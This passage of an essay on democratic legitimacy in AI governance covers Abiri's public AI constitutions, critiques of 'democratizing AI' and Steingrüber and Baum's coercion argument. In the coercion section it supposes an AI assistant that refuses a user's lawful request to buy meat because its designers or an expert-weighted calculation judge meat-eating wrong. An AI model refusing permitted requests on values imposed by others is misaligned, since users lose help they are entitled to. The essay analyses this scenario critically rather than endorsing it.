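If S is 10 and H is 4, p has to be above 40%. Companies and governments may therefore be willing to slow down if something can assure them that the others will too. Outside evaluators can help, but Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival government would believe evaluators who were brought in by the companies and used the companies' own definitions of danger. They think the assurance has to come from a witness all sides find credible.

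The argument depends on the payoffs. A government that prefers racing while its rivals hold back to a shared slowdown will race even if it is certain that they will hold back. An assembly also cannot inspect a data centre, so it would have to rely on evaluators too. Both governments would have to trust the assembly, which would be hard for rivals who may each suspect the other of influencing the draw. The lockdown experiment suggests that a citizens' body does little to persuade people who distrust it, and the same may be true of officials. A world assembly might still press governments through their own citizens, but in the seven-country survey Americans had no clear preference for international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

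In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2025) proposes that each country write its own AI constitution with the public's help. Every company offering an advanced model there would have to use the constitution in training. The process would start with public education and an open call for proposals. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives would then write the text, partly shielded from public pressure, and voters or an elected body would decide whether to ratify it. Special courts would hear complaints that an AI system had broken the constitution, and developers could use the rulings to train later models.

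This proposal would address several weaknesses of company consultations. A company could not quietly drop the rules, and anyone who suspected a model of breaking them could go to court. If ratification were by referendum, everybody would have a vote, and voters could reject the text, as Chileans did. In Ireland, having a vote raised perceived fairness and acceptance more than an assembly did.

In a low-trust society, however, each of these safeguards needs some trust to work. An AI court will not reassure people who think judges are corrupt. The small drafting group is an obvious target for elite capture, just as Afghan councils could decide which projects reached the ballot. Abiri accepts that public authorship will look ceremonial unless the members are credibly representative, the proceedings are public, and the institution has to adopt the proposals or explain why not. The proposal is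 also a thought experiment, since it assumes that training on a written constitution reliably controls how a model behaves.

### The case against, and some replies

Critics doubt that more participation is the right goal. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. The first is that the demand for wider participation rests on weak grounds. Participation takes time, money and personal commitment, which some people can spare more easily than others. According to *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, Himmelreich would leave the task to existing political institutions.

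That is a reasonable answer in Switzerland or Norway, where most people trust their government and can vote it out. It is much less attractive where people distrust those institutions for good reason, though a government that cannot run an honest ministry may not be able to run an honest assembly either. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general, identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means.

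Companies benefit when people confuse access to AI with control over it. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues argue that technology firms use the language of democracy without considering how people could govern AI collectively. They recall a toy laboratory sold to American parents in the 1950s, which gave children access to real uranium but gave the public no control over nuclear power. Consultation can mislead in a similar way. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on an OpenAI project that supported outside teams' experiments with public input, warns that the process is "participatory in name only" if the model's owners have already decided what it is for.

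In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) take the case for democracy more seriously than most sceptics do and examine what its defenders would have to prove. Reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can show conclusively who is right, so a company cannot justify building its own values into an AI system simply by saying they are correct. Giving everyone affected a say might provide a political justification instead.

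Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think that eating meat is wrong. The assistant has not ordered anyone to become a vegetarian, but it may have stopped them from doing what they want. To show that this calls for democratic control, a defender has to establish four things:

- A company can coerce people through the rules it gives its AI.
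- This coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic process could justify it.
- Experts could not solve the problem in some other way.

The first claim depends on whether people have alternatives. If the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan supermarket's refusal to sell meat. If everyone has to use the same assistant, it may be. A government or regulator could therefore prevent much of the coercion by making sure people can choose between AI systems with different rules. This would also suit people who distrust all the rule-makers, because they would not have to agree on one.

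People who depend on a benefits office or a police force that uses AI cannot switch to another provider, so the argument for giving them a public say is much stronger than it is for people who can. In a low-trust society, however, the government they distrust would probably organise the consultation.

The third claim faces two problems. First, any democratic process needs rules, such as equal votes, and some of the people affected may reject those too. Using the process to justify its own rules would be circular. Second, people with very different values may agree on very little. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, for example, the scoring formula left out most of what divided the participants. Someone still has to decide the controversial cases, and the people who lose can complain that others have imposed their values on them.

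Public disagreement makes it difficult to base AI rules on public input, but elected governments face the same difficulty. Few people think disagreement about taxes is a reason to deny citizens a vote on them. Majority decisions can still be justified if the losing side has had a fair hearing and can try again, though distrustful people may not believe that either condition holds.

As for experts, Steingrüber and Baum suggest that they could use a method designed for moral uncertainty. For each option, the experts would score how good it is according to each moral view, multiply each score by the probability that the view is correct, and add up the results. Suppose they give a 30% chance to the view that buying meat is seriously wrong and a 70% chance to the view that it is harmless:

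| | Meat is seriously wrong (30%) | Meat is harmless (70%) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant buys meat | −10 | +1 | −2.3 |
| The assistant refuses | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the assistant could refuse even though the experts think meat is probably harmless. A philosopher might find this convincing, but a person who already distrusts experts would see a panel choosing the numbers and then refusing to sell them meat. The method may provide a moral justification without increasing perceived legitimacy.

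Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough on their own, and that the hard part is deciding which questions to give to each. Xiyue (2026) suggests one way to divide them in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Citizens' assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires specialised knowledge and often has to be done quickly. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has set in advance, and another assembly could later examine whether they did.

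Where people distrust the government, the review afterwards may be the most valuable of these tasks. They have little reason to believe a promise about how officials will use AI, but they might believe fellow citizens who have examined what the officials did. The assembly would need access to the evidence, which a government or company with something to hide has good reason to refuse.
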